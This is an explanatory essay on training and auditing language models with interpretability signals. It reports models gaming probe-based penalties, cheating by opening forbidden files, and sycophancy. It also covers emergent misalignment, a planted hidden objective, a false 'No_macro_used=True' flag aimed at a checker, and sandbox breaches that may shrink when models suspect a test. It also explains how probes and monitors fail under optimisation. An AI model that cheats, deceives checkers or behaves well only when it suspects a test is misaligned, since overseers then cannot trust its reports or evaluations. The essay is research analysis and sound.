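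Hallucinations fell by 58% on 999 held-out questions. This result depends on the probes still running alongside the trained model and picking the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Goodfire's web summary, *Features as Rewards*, splits the reduction into three parts. Of every 100 hallucinations from the original model, the trained model avoids 10 by itself. Corrections placed in the text prevent another 35 by keeping later sentences from building on a mistake, and the model fixes or withdraws about 12.5.

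Much of this reduction doesn't require training, since the original model already hallucinated roughly 31% less when it was run with the same probes and corrections were inserted into its text. The trained model's 10% improvement without that help is the better measure of how optimising against the probes changed its behaviour.

The method cost about 2,500 dollars for some 360 training steps, and the same money would have paid for only three to five steps with Gemini as the judge. The probes also worked equally well on the trained model's own activations. Goodfire takes this as a sign that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations, but the probes read a frozen copy during training, so the model gained nothing by changing its representations. These probes were fitted to checked claims for this purpose, so their success is weak evidence about a feature that someone picks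 from an SAE by its label.

### Frozen and updated probes

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, tested the attached score. They started from two small models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B, and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the refusal direction. They fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. At each of 50 steps, the model answered 16 prompts, and every token with a probe score $z$ added a cost of

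$$\max(0,\ 1 + z).$$

The probe classifies a token as harmful when $z$ is above 0, so one loss term pushed $z$ to −1 or lower on every token. A second term kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions. The training included no examples of refusals.

With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, so the training fully succeeded by the probe's measure. But a judge model that rated the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) still gave them more than 0.40 on average. This failure is an example of Goodhart's law, and it occurred with every kind of probe tested.

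The outcome changed when they adjusted the probe after each update, using the same labelled answers but fresh activations from the changed model. Harmfulness fell substantially, while scores for knowledge, mathematics and following instructions stayed close to the original model's. Fitting a new probe each time worked about as well.

The models had still not learned to refuse. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers from the selected models. The trained Llama answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, after defining a "bomb" in cooking as an exceptionally tasty dish. Other answers looked compliant but left out the substance, such as a hacking program with a comment where the code should have been. A large share of the answers, particularly from Mistral, was broken text.

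The fajitas are consistent with the objective, which rewarded activations that the probe scored as harmless. Anyone who expected polite refusals was assuming a second behaviour that the name "harmfulness" doesn't imply. One benefit of the training was that harmfulness barely changed when Libon and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the selected models. The change was between −0.03 and +0.07, while harmfulness in ordinary Llama 3 8B rose from 0.09 to 0.76. Removing the direction had little effect on the probe-trained models because they hardly refuse at all, whereas the ordinary model depends on refusing.

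Honesty training gave more natural answers. Before training, Qwen3-14B was honest on 47% of prompts that pressured it to contradict its own beliefs. Training with a continuously updated linear probe raised this to 63%, and training with a detector that combined several probes raised it to 75%. Asked to prove that *T. rex* never existed, the trained model challenged the premise and stayed on the subject. The figures are probably somewhat high, because Libon and colleagues used the same 100 prompts to choose the best checkpoint (a saved stage of training) and to score it. With so few prompts, the combined detector's lead over the single probe could also be due to chance.

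### Penalising what a model expresses

Training a model against "harmfulness" can mean training it not to write harmful text, or not to base some decision on whether a text is harmful. Fel and colleagues call the first target *expression* and the second *reliance*. A model that refuses a harmful request relies on recognising harm without expressing any. A model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender, and even mention it, provided the gender doesn't affect the score.

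The experiment tested an expression penalty by training Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target. A file contained the exact number, but the instructions forbade the model to open it. The reward was 1 for a solution on the first attempt, 0.9 for one on the second, and 0 for failure, whether or not the model had opened the file.

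The reward with the penalty was

$$R' = R - \lambda z,$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward and $z$ is the feature's highest score during the attempt. They standardised $z$ within each group of 32 attempts, so an average attempt scores 0, and set $\lambda$ to at most 0.4. At that strength, a first-attempt solution one standard deviation above the average is worth 0.6, and one that is a standard deviation below it is worth 1.4.

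Without the penalty, the model opened the file in about 15% of attempts at first and in 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Penalizing a random direction gave the same result. Penalizing the real directions almost eliminated cheating, and honest solutions reached 96–98%. Discarding the attempts that cheated worked in only one of three runs.

The change carried over to chess puzzles that the model had never trained on, where a different forbidden file held the best move. The original model cheated by opening that file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary Countdown training, it cheated in 99%. After training with the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.4% and solved between 48% and 71% honestly. This result is stronger than the one in Countdown, because the model can't have merely learned to avoid one file name.

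However, the model had an easy alternative to cheating. The Countdown target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could earn full reward by learning this pattern and leaving the file alone. A penalty may work less well when the alternative to cheating is hard. The best chess result also used activations from a separate, larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, whose size could explain part of the advantage.

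### Penalising what a model relies on

An expression penalty needs answers that show the unwanted behaviour. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) rewrote training examples for 5% of prompts to teach Llama 3.1 8B traits such as overconfidence. The rewritten answers visibly contained the traits, and subtracting a feature's score from the reward then substantially reduced those traits.

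The source of sycophancy in the open model OLMo 3 is harder to locate. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model becomes more likely to abandon an answer when the user objects. But a judge model flagged sycophancy in less than 1% of the data, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones. Fel and colleagues tried filtering the data and penalising the feature in individual answers. Both reduced sycophancy only by making the model learn less, much as a lower learning rate would.

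They had more success with a penalty on reliance. Let $s(\mathbf{r})$ be how strongly the model favours the preferred answer, calculated from the activation $\mathbf{r}$, and let $\mathbf{v}$ be the sycophancy direction, with length 1. The penalty is the average square of

$$\nu = \big(\nabla s(\mathbf{r}) \cdot \mathbf{v}\big)\,(\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{v}).$$

The first factor is how much the preference changes when the activation moves along $\mathbf{v}$, and the second is how much of $\mathbf{v}$ is present. If a hiring model's score were $2 \times \text{skill} + 0.5 \times \text{gender}$, with gender coded as 1, then $\nu$ for the gender direction would be 0.5. Training would push the 0.5 towards zero, but the model could still represent gender. This comes close to penalising what Che and Li call use, although the slope at one point is only a local estimate of use.

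With this penalty, OLMo 3 7B kept almost all the benchmark gains from training, and its sycophancy stayed near the earlier level. The method also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Other measures of reliance, such as swapping in the value from another example, gave results similar to those from filtering, so success depended on the formula as well as the feature.

The choice of direction also mattered. In an experiment with an image classifier, every land bird in the training photos stood in front of land and every waterbird in front of water, so the background perfectly predicted the type of bird. A penalty along the difference of means between backgrounds raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background to about 90%, compared with about 80% for a penalty along the direction of a trained probe. As with steering, the direction that best detects a concept may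 not be the best one to penalize.

The closest case to training against a named SAE feature comes from chest X-rays. A classifier for collapsed lungs can learn to look for the drain doctors insert to treat them. Fel and colleagues had a language model label SAE features and rate how clearly each one marked a tube or drain. They used the top-rated features to sort X-rays into those that probably had a drain and those that probably didn't, took the differences between the two groups, and penalised the classifier's reliance on those differences. Accuracy in the worst group started at 33.3%, and several versions of this method matched or beat the 56.0% from training on balanced data.

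Each of the four test groups had only 25 patients, so the lead over balanced training may be noise. Still, the labels were accurate enough to be useful for sorting images. The researchers also got better results from several directions together than from one, which is another reason not to train against only a single feature.

### What long training does to the answers

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmlessness experiment with a frozen copy and a difference-of-means direction. They compared this setup with Libon and colleagues' attached probe, which is updated continuously. The table gives results on prompts that were not used to select either method's checkpoint. The last column shows how often the original probe, fixed before training, ranks a harmful answer above a harmless one.

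| Model and training | Harmfulness (0 to 1) | Safe requests answered | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.73 | 91% | 87% |
| Mistral, attached probe | 0.21 | 91% | 64% |
| Mistral, frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 84% |
| Llama, before training | 0.72 | 89% | 87% |
| Llama, attached probe | 0.30 | 86% | 52% |
| Llama, frozen copy | 0.03 | 81% | 85% |

The frozen copy removed nearly all harmful answers and preserved the original probe. On these prompts, Mistral went from answering 91% of safe requests to 67%, a larger drop than "a few more refusals", as Fel and colleagues describe it, suggests. They had selected checkpoints that answered at least 80% of a different set of safe requests, and Mistral's only just met that threshold. A checkpoint selected this way tends to have passed partly by luck, so a lower figure on new prompts isn't surprising.

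The methods in the table differ in more than where the score comes from. Fel and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by starting with training on a frozen copy and adding an attached penalty from a fixed probe. The original probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 67% in Mistral and from 84% to 74% in Llama. This is good evidence that the gradient through the score causes the damage, although they ran each setting only once.

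All these results come from 50 updates. When the frozen-copy training continued to 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, harmfulness stayed near 0.01 and the original probe kept working, but the answers became useless. Asked for a defamatory article, Mistral produced a monologue about its commitment to legal and ethical behaviour. Llama strung together phrases about what was not lawful or ethical. Mistral answered only 40% of the safe requests, and Llama only 58%.

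Bhalla and colleagues present a standard result that helps to explain this. If training maximises the reward $R - \lambda z$ with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the original model $\pi_0$, the ideal end point is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R - \lambda z}{\beta}\right).$$

With $\lambda/\beta = 2$, an answer that scores one point lower than another becomes $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely relative to it. Only the score counts, so a rambling speech that scores below a short refusal gains probability relative to the refusal. The long runs had no other reward, and the term that kept the model close to its original behaviour covered only ordinary instructions, so it did little to keep answers to harmful requests readable.

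A frozen copy therefore prevents training from changing how a given text is scored, but the model can still learn to write odd texts that score low. The ratings for legibility and relevance in Goodfire's hallucination reward are one safeguard, and a limit on length is another. Developers also need to read the answers during training, because here the harmfulness score and the probe both looked excellent throughout.

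### What a refitted probe can show

After a model is trained against a feature, the original probe may no longer detect the concept even though the model still represents it. To test for this, a researcher runs labelled texts through the trained model, fits a new probe to the activations, and tests it on other texts.

Refitted probes could still detect the behaviour in these studies. In Countdown, the original probe's accuracy at recognising forbidden file access fell from 98% to 57% after training with an attached score, but a refitted probe reached 97–98%. For sycophancy, the original direction's accuracy at ranking examples fell from 98% to 93%, while a refitted probe ranked them perfectly. Libon and colleagues also found that refitted probes ranked harmful and harmless answers about as well as before training. A developer with labelled examples could therefore have built a working monitor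 for each of these models.

A refitted probe that works well isn't evidence that the model's behaviour has changed. Refitting worked just as well on the models that Libon and colleagues had trained against frozen linear probes, with 88% for Mistral and 90% for Llama, even though those models still gave harmful answers. The test mainly measures whether a model can tell two kinds of text apart, which it can do whether or not it behaves well.

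The results also depend on the test texts. In the main harmfulness test, the answers came from an existing dataset, and in Countdown they came from the original model. The results show that the trained model distinguishes these texts, but not how well a probe would catch the trained model's own misbehaviour. For honesty, refitted probes scored 98–99% on the kind of text they were fitted to but only 69–72% on the pressure prompts used to measure honesty. The score on those prompts was only 73% for the untrained model, so training didn't cause the problem. Still, a developer who saw only the 98–99% figure would be overconfident.

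A refitted probe can also detect the topic. In one of the trained Llama's harmless recipes, a refitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The probe may have been detecting what was left of the request, or just a word common in harmful texts.

If refitting fails, the concept may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Fel and colleagues then try a more flexible classifier, another layer, and finally a separate model that examines only the input or the output. None of these tests shows whether the trained model *uses* the concept. Finding that out still requires an intervention. The tests also need labelled examples, which are hardest to get for the behaviour people worry about most, a kind of deception that nobody has noticed yet.

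### The dispute over training on internal signals

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, calls training an AI with interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes him alongside an earlier warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The argument is that penalizing detected bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect. If that happens, developers lose a tool that could have warned them, just when its readings look most reassuring. The essay agrees that the practice deserves its bad reputation but defends it under certain conditions.

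Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, defends using interpretability techniques in training in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He accepts that simply training through a probe can ruin the probe. He wants developers to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model and to avoid fighting gradient descent. For example, he expects that deleting the pirate direction from each update will eventually fail if the training data still reward talking like a pirate. He suggests using one set of interpretability techniques for training and another for testing, so that the test remains independent.

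Keeping the tests independent of training may be difficult. In the harmlessness experiments, the attached penalty acted on layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, so a probe of the same kind at a different layer was not a separate test. A test can also become a target without being part of the training objective. A developer who trains ten models and keeps the one with the lowest "deception" score has selected against that feature, and adjusting the reward after each bad reading has a similar effect. Fel and colleagues point out that ordinary training already applies such indirect pressure.

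Most of the favourable evidence, including the work on hallucinations, reward hacking and sycophancy, comes from researchers at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Libon and colleagues, from ETH Zurich and research institutes in Tübingen, also found that refitted probes worked, which provides some outside support. But their experiments also contain the clearest example of what critics fear, in which a frozen probe's readings indicated success while the model kept giving harmful answers.

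In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), Neel Nanda defends the research but doesn't endorse using the technique in the most advanced models. He doesn't know whether that would do more good than harm, and argues that it would be a mistake not to find out. His position seems right for experiments on small models that nobody deploys. Fel and colleagues concede that it is an open question whether their mostly favourable results will hold for frontier models and training runs, and their long runs suggest that fifty updates is too short a test.

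## Using a feature as evidence about a model

People also cite features to explain a model's behaviour, even when they don't plan to steer or train with them. An auditor might say that a model gave cruel advice because fine-tuning had strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, or that it behaved well in a safety test because it had recognised the test. Such claims can influence whether a company releases a model, and there is usually no known answer to check them against. Their credibility depends on what evidence could have proved them wrong.

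An SAE may have dozens or hundreds of features active on a single token, so an auditor who already knows what the model did will probably find a label that seems to explain it. The auditor should therefore test the explanation by using it to predict something nobody has checked yet. They also need to intervene on the feature, because its activity is only evidence of an association with the behavior.

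A second method adds the most evidence when its errors have different causes from the first method's. If two methods each support a false explanation 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will support it 1% of the time. If the second method repeats 80% of the first one's errors, both will support it 8% of the time, so the second adds little. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* raises this problem about Anthropic's safety testing. The models that evaluated Opus 4.8 came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

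### Persona features

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They think GPT-4o had already learned from its original training text to imitate unpleasant characters, and that training on bad advice makes it imitate such a character more strongly, including the character's other habits.

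"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" describes an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer. The researchers ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest was active on quotes from morally dubious characters and on prompts that ask a model to play a character without rules, so they named it "toxic persona". Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The subtraction result is good evidence that the feature controls misalignment, because the researchers had selected it only for its effect when added, and subtracting it could have failed to reduce misalignment.

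The rise in the feature's activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones, but this is slightly weaker evidence of association than it looks, because the researchers had ranked the features by their rise in nine of those same misaligned models. Mixing good and bad training data gave a better test. With 5% bad data, the feature was already more active, although the model's misalignment score was zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues see the rise at 5% as a possible early warning, but it could equally be a false alarm, unless the models trained on 5% bad data misbehave in ways the tests missed.

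Some evidence for a persona doesn't depend on the SAE. OpenAI's o3-mini writes out its reasoning before it answers, and after training that rewarded bad answers, this reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". That supports the general idea of a persona, but it comes from a different model and is weak evidence about this particular feature. The toxic persona feature also can't be the whole explanation. Models trained on bad advice make factual errors as well as illegal suggestions, and steering with the feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors.

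In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice from the same field, so that features for medicine or law would mostly cancel out. They then picked 126 features whose labels suggested a link with misalignment, and 25 of these produced misalignment when amplified.

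The labels were useful here. In three of the models, the researchers also steered with features drawn at random from the 200 whose activity had risen most. At the best strength for each feature, steering with the random ones produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. The chosen features had a slight advantage because the researchers tried extra strengths for promising ones, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. How much a feature's activity had risen did not predict how well it steered.

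Steering one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The gap suggests that steering this strongly does something fine-tuning didn't. To test whether the feature alone is enough to cause the misalignment seen after fine-tuning, someone would have to copy its values from the fine-tuned model into the original. These experiments instead chose each steering strength by its effect on the answers.

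Evidence that the misaligned models use these features is mixed. Subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce it, while amplifying a feature for polite uncertainty cut Gemma 2's misalignment after medical training from 27.5% to 1.25%. An edit that stops a behaviour doesn't identify its cause if seemingly unrelated edits can also stop it. An earlier informal study of Llama and Qwen provides more direct evidence. Setting ten misalignment-related features to zero at one layer considerably reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them. The study also found that many of these features became more active, though by a smaller amount, in a model trained on good medical advice.

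Vetter and colleagues also tested whether training a model on text that strongly activates these features misaligns it, as it should if strengthening the features is enough. They searched a million web documents for such text, and training on the top thousand for each feature raised the feature's activity in 21 of 23 cases. But these human-written documents didn't reliably produce coherent misalignment, even when the researchers reformatted them as answers to prompts. Artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents did produce it, at a rate of up to 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. Raising a feature's activity therefore doesn't seem to be enough by itself to misalign a model, although training on web documents often made the models incoherent, which could have hidden some misalignment.

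### Natural language autoencoders

Instead of labelling features one at a time, an auditor can train a language model to describe a whole activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this at Anthropic with two modules. The *verbalizer* is a copy of the model under study. It receives one activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description, $z$. The *reconstructor* is a copy of the model's earlier layers. It reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation $\mathbf{h}$. Training minimises the average error

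$$\|\mathbf{h} - \mathrm{reconstructor}(z)\|^2.$$

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers started with Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of short texts. The verbalizer learned to turn an activation into a summary, and the reconstructor learned to turn a summary into an activation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that gave a small reconstruction error, while the reconstructor trained on the verbalizer's latest descriptions. The share of variance explained rose from 30–40% to 60–80%.

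The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two modules could have developed a private code. But paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so their ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information.

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with answers in the original language, and they later found such data.

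This is the audit's best-supported finding, because the researchers made a specific prediction and checked it without the verbalizer. The finding supports an association and identifies a likely origin for the behaviour. To show that the model's representation of a Russian-speaking user caused a particular reply, the researchers would also have had to edit that representation and test whether the reply changed.

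In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how SAE features contribute to an output. The graph contained a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was active before the tool ran, and this early answer influenced the output more than the tool's result did. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The attribution graph supports the claim that the model calculated the answer early, but it doesn't establish whether the model intended to deceive.

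They also used descriptions to steer Opus 4.6. They asked it for a random odd number, but included a formula rewarding even numbers in the system prompt, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered with the difference between the two outputs at a single token. This produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

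A similar edit changed the planned rhyme in a couplet from "rabbit" to "mouse" about half the time. But when the researchers replaced the activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, at its ordinary length, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. As with the unknown-entity feature, strong enough steering gave evidence of control, but a more natural replacement had no effect. The researchers may have used the wrong layer, since the same replacement worked in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer already known to matter for rhymes.

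Descriptions often contain invented details. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that claims about general themes were right about 64% of the time and specific claims about 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which were more often true. They could measure accuracy only for claims about the text the model had read, and no comparable check exists for claims about what the model was thinking.

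### When the description comes from the reader

A verbalizer's description can include world knowledge that the activation does not contain. In one example, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a particular chronicle that did not appear in the text.

Training can reward a false description over a true one. Suppose an activation has 3 units along a direction for Korean royal history and none along the direction for a particular chronicle. If the verbalizer names the chronicle, the reconstructor might return 3 units of Korean royal history and 0.5 of the chronicle, for a squared error of $0.5^2 = 0.25$. If it instead writes only the true claim that the text is about an Asian court, the reconstructor might return 2 units of Korean royal history, for a squared error of $(3-2)^2 = 1$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, however, that deleting true claims generally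 damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

The same problem affects their most impressive test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the learned scoring models used in chatbot training. From artificial documents, the model learned of 52 fictional errors, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. It was then trained to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. Because the researchers had planted the objective, they could check whether an audit had found it.

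Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them identified the objective. The fastest used SAE features, but Marks and colleagues concluded that a simpler search for texts with similar meanings could have led to the same discovery. All three teams could search the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents that could not search that data. The Decoder reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder found the root cause in 12% of runs, while agents that could only talk to the model or use an SAE almost never did.

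Some descriptions named the fictional Oxford study that had supposedly discovered the errors. The verbalizer hadn't been trained on the artificial documents, but it started as a copy of the model that had. A recipe with chocolate in it might have been enough to make the copy mention the study. This hardly matters to an auditor looking for a hidden objective, since the copy's knowledge of the study came from the suspect model, but it matters a lot to anyone who claims that the model was representing the study while it wrote the recipe. To test that claim, one could start the verbalizer from a version of the model that had never seen the documents. If its descriptions of the same activations still mentioned errors in reward models, the information probably came from the activations.

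If we ask the model directly, it can reread the whole conversation and add new conclusions to its answer. A verbalizer can add less because it receives only one activation. SAEs and probes can add still less because each applies only a simple calculation to the activation, but a person still has to interpret the result.

The reader's knowledge also matters for claims about motives. In a training task that forbade macros, Claude Mythos Preview used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions labeled this a trick to mislead a checker, though no such motive appeared in the model's written reasoning. The Decoder presents it as a deliberate attempt at deception, which may be right. But almost anyone who saw that line would suspect the same motive, and a verbalizer might produce the same explanation if its input represented a false flag in some code. To test the explanation, researchers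 could edit the supposed thought about a checker and see whether the line disappears. Without such a test, the descriptions are at most evidence of an association.

### Probes for reward hacking

A probe's name can overstate what the probe measures, even though a probe can't invent an explanation. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a direction that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. Goodfire found the direction by taking a difference of means from simple, artificial code examples. On internet text, it was most active on passages such as one about computer makers who design their machines to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast. Because the direction came from code but also responds to ordinary prose about gaming a measure, it probably tracks something fairly abstract.

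That is good evidence of an association with the idea of cheating. The title makes the stronger claim that a model represents its *own* behaviour as cheating. A useful hard negative would be a model working honestly while reviewing another program's attempts to cheat. If the probe responded just as strongly there, it would be detecting the topic of cheating rather than the model's own behaviour.

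The definition of hacking also affects the results. Goodfire found hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for AI agents. Its examples include copying a memorised solution after being told not to, which is clearly cheating, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, both of which an honest model could do. A probe that scored well against such a broad definition might partly be detecting thoughts about tests.

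High rates of hacking also make a probe look precise, since a larger share of its alarms would be false where hacking is rarer. A developer who wants to use the probe on ordinary work therefore needs to know its false alarm rate on honest attempts. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, for example, limits false alarms to 1% of neutral conversations and then measures how much deception its probe still catches.

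Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that a language model misses when reading the written reasoning. The second result matters more for a monitor, because simpler methods are sometimes enough. In *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a small Qwen model learned to exploit a planted bug in an arithmetic task. Probes detected this almost perfectly, but so did simple checks on the output, because the model copied a value from the prompt.

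A direction only has to be associated with cheating to be useful for monitoring, but explaining *why* a model cheated would require editing the direction. The Countdown experiments suggest that this is worth trying, because a penalty on related directions almost eliminated cheating. However, those experiments involved training a different model, so they don't show that these three models rely on the direction.

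### Evaluation awareness in system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report of test results, with each major model. These tests are less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises them. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses steering experiments that examined this possibility in the assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has run similar experiments on later models.

For Opus 4.6, the researchers computed the difference in activations between matched prompts that did and didn't say the model was being tested. They added or subtracted the resulting vectors at every layer, at strengths of up to a tenth of the activation's typical length at the middle layer. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful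 system prompts. Other results changed little.

Anthropic gives two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse when it doesn't suspect a test, which would make the ordinary results too optimistic. Or wondering about tests may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it would do the same with real users. thezvi remarks that this shouldn't be hard to test. One way would be to suppress the representation on realistic requests that already raise little suspicion. If cooperation with misuse still rises, the first explanation can't account for the increase.

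The matched prompt helps isolate the concept, but it doesn't control for the effects of steering itself. For that, researchers need vectors of the same length, built the same way from prompts that differ in something irrelevant, such as whether they mention the weather.

Natural language autoencoders gave a second measure of Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted a transcript as aware if the autoencoder's description of any of them referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The 5% threshold is low, because with 50 descriptions per transcript, a grader that was wrong about one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. Two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work also counted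 as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The researchers then changed how much the situation resembled a test. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried, although several differences were within the noise. Steering with the awareness vectors also moved the measure as expected. The steering result is weaker evidence, because finding "test" in the descriptions after adding a "test" direction to the activations mainly shows that the verbalizer can read that direction. The rewritten prompts are a better check because they don't edit the activations directly. However, Claude models did the rewriting, the describing and the grading, so these steps may share mistakes.

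OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, edited the written reasoning of OpenAI models rather than their activations, according to The Decoder. Removing thoughts about being tested made covert misbehaviour more common, and adding them made it rarer. This supports the general claim that suspicion of a test can improve behaviour, but the evidence comes from another company's models and covers only suspicion that the models put into words. For Claude, there is reasonable evidence that the vectors are associated with evaluation awareness and some evidence that they control a few behaviours. It is still unclear whether Claude normally uses these representations when it behaves well.

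The effect may differ between models. Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.7 with the same three vectors and found a slightly larger effect on deception and on leaving out important information, though it still called the effect modest. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic judged the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low.

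The newest models are Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model that Anthropic released in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees with Anthropic that their misalignment risk is low. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of both versions than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

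Mythos 5.2 was tested in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. It used files or passwords from outside the sandbox 3.1% of the time, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The improvement may be real, or the newer model may have recognised more often that it was in a test. Researchers could repeat the scenarios with vectors that suppress evaluation awareness, and again with comparison vectors of the same length. If the rate rose much more with the awareness-suppressing vectors, some of the improvement would probably depend on the model recognising the test.
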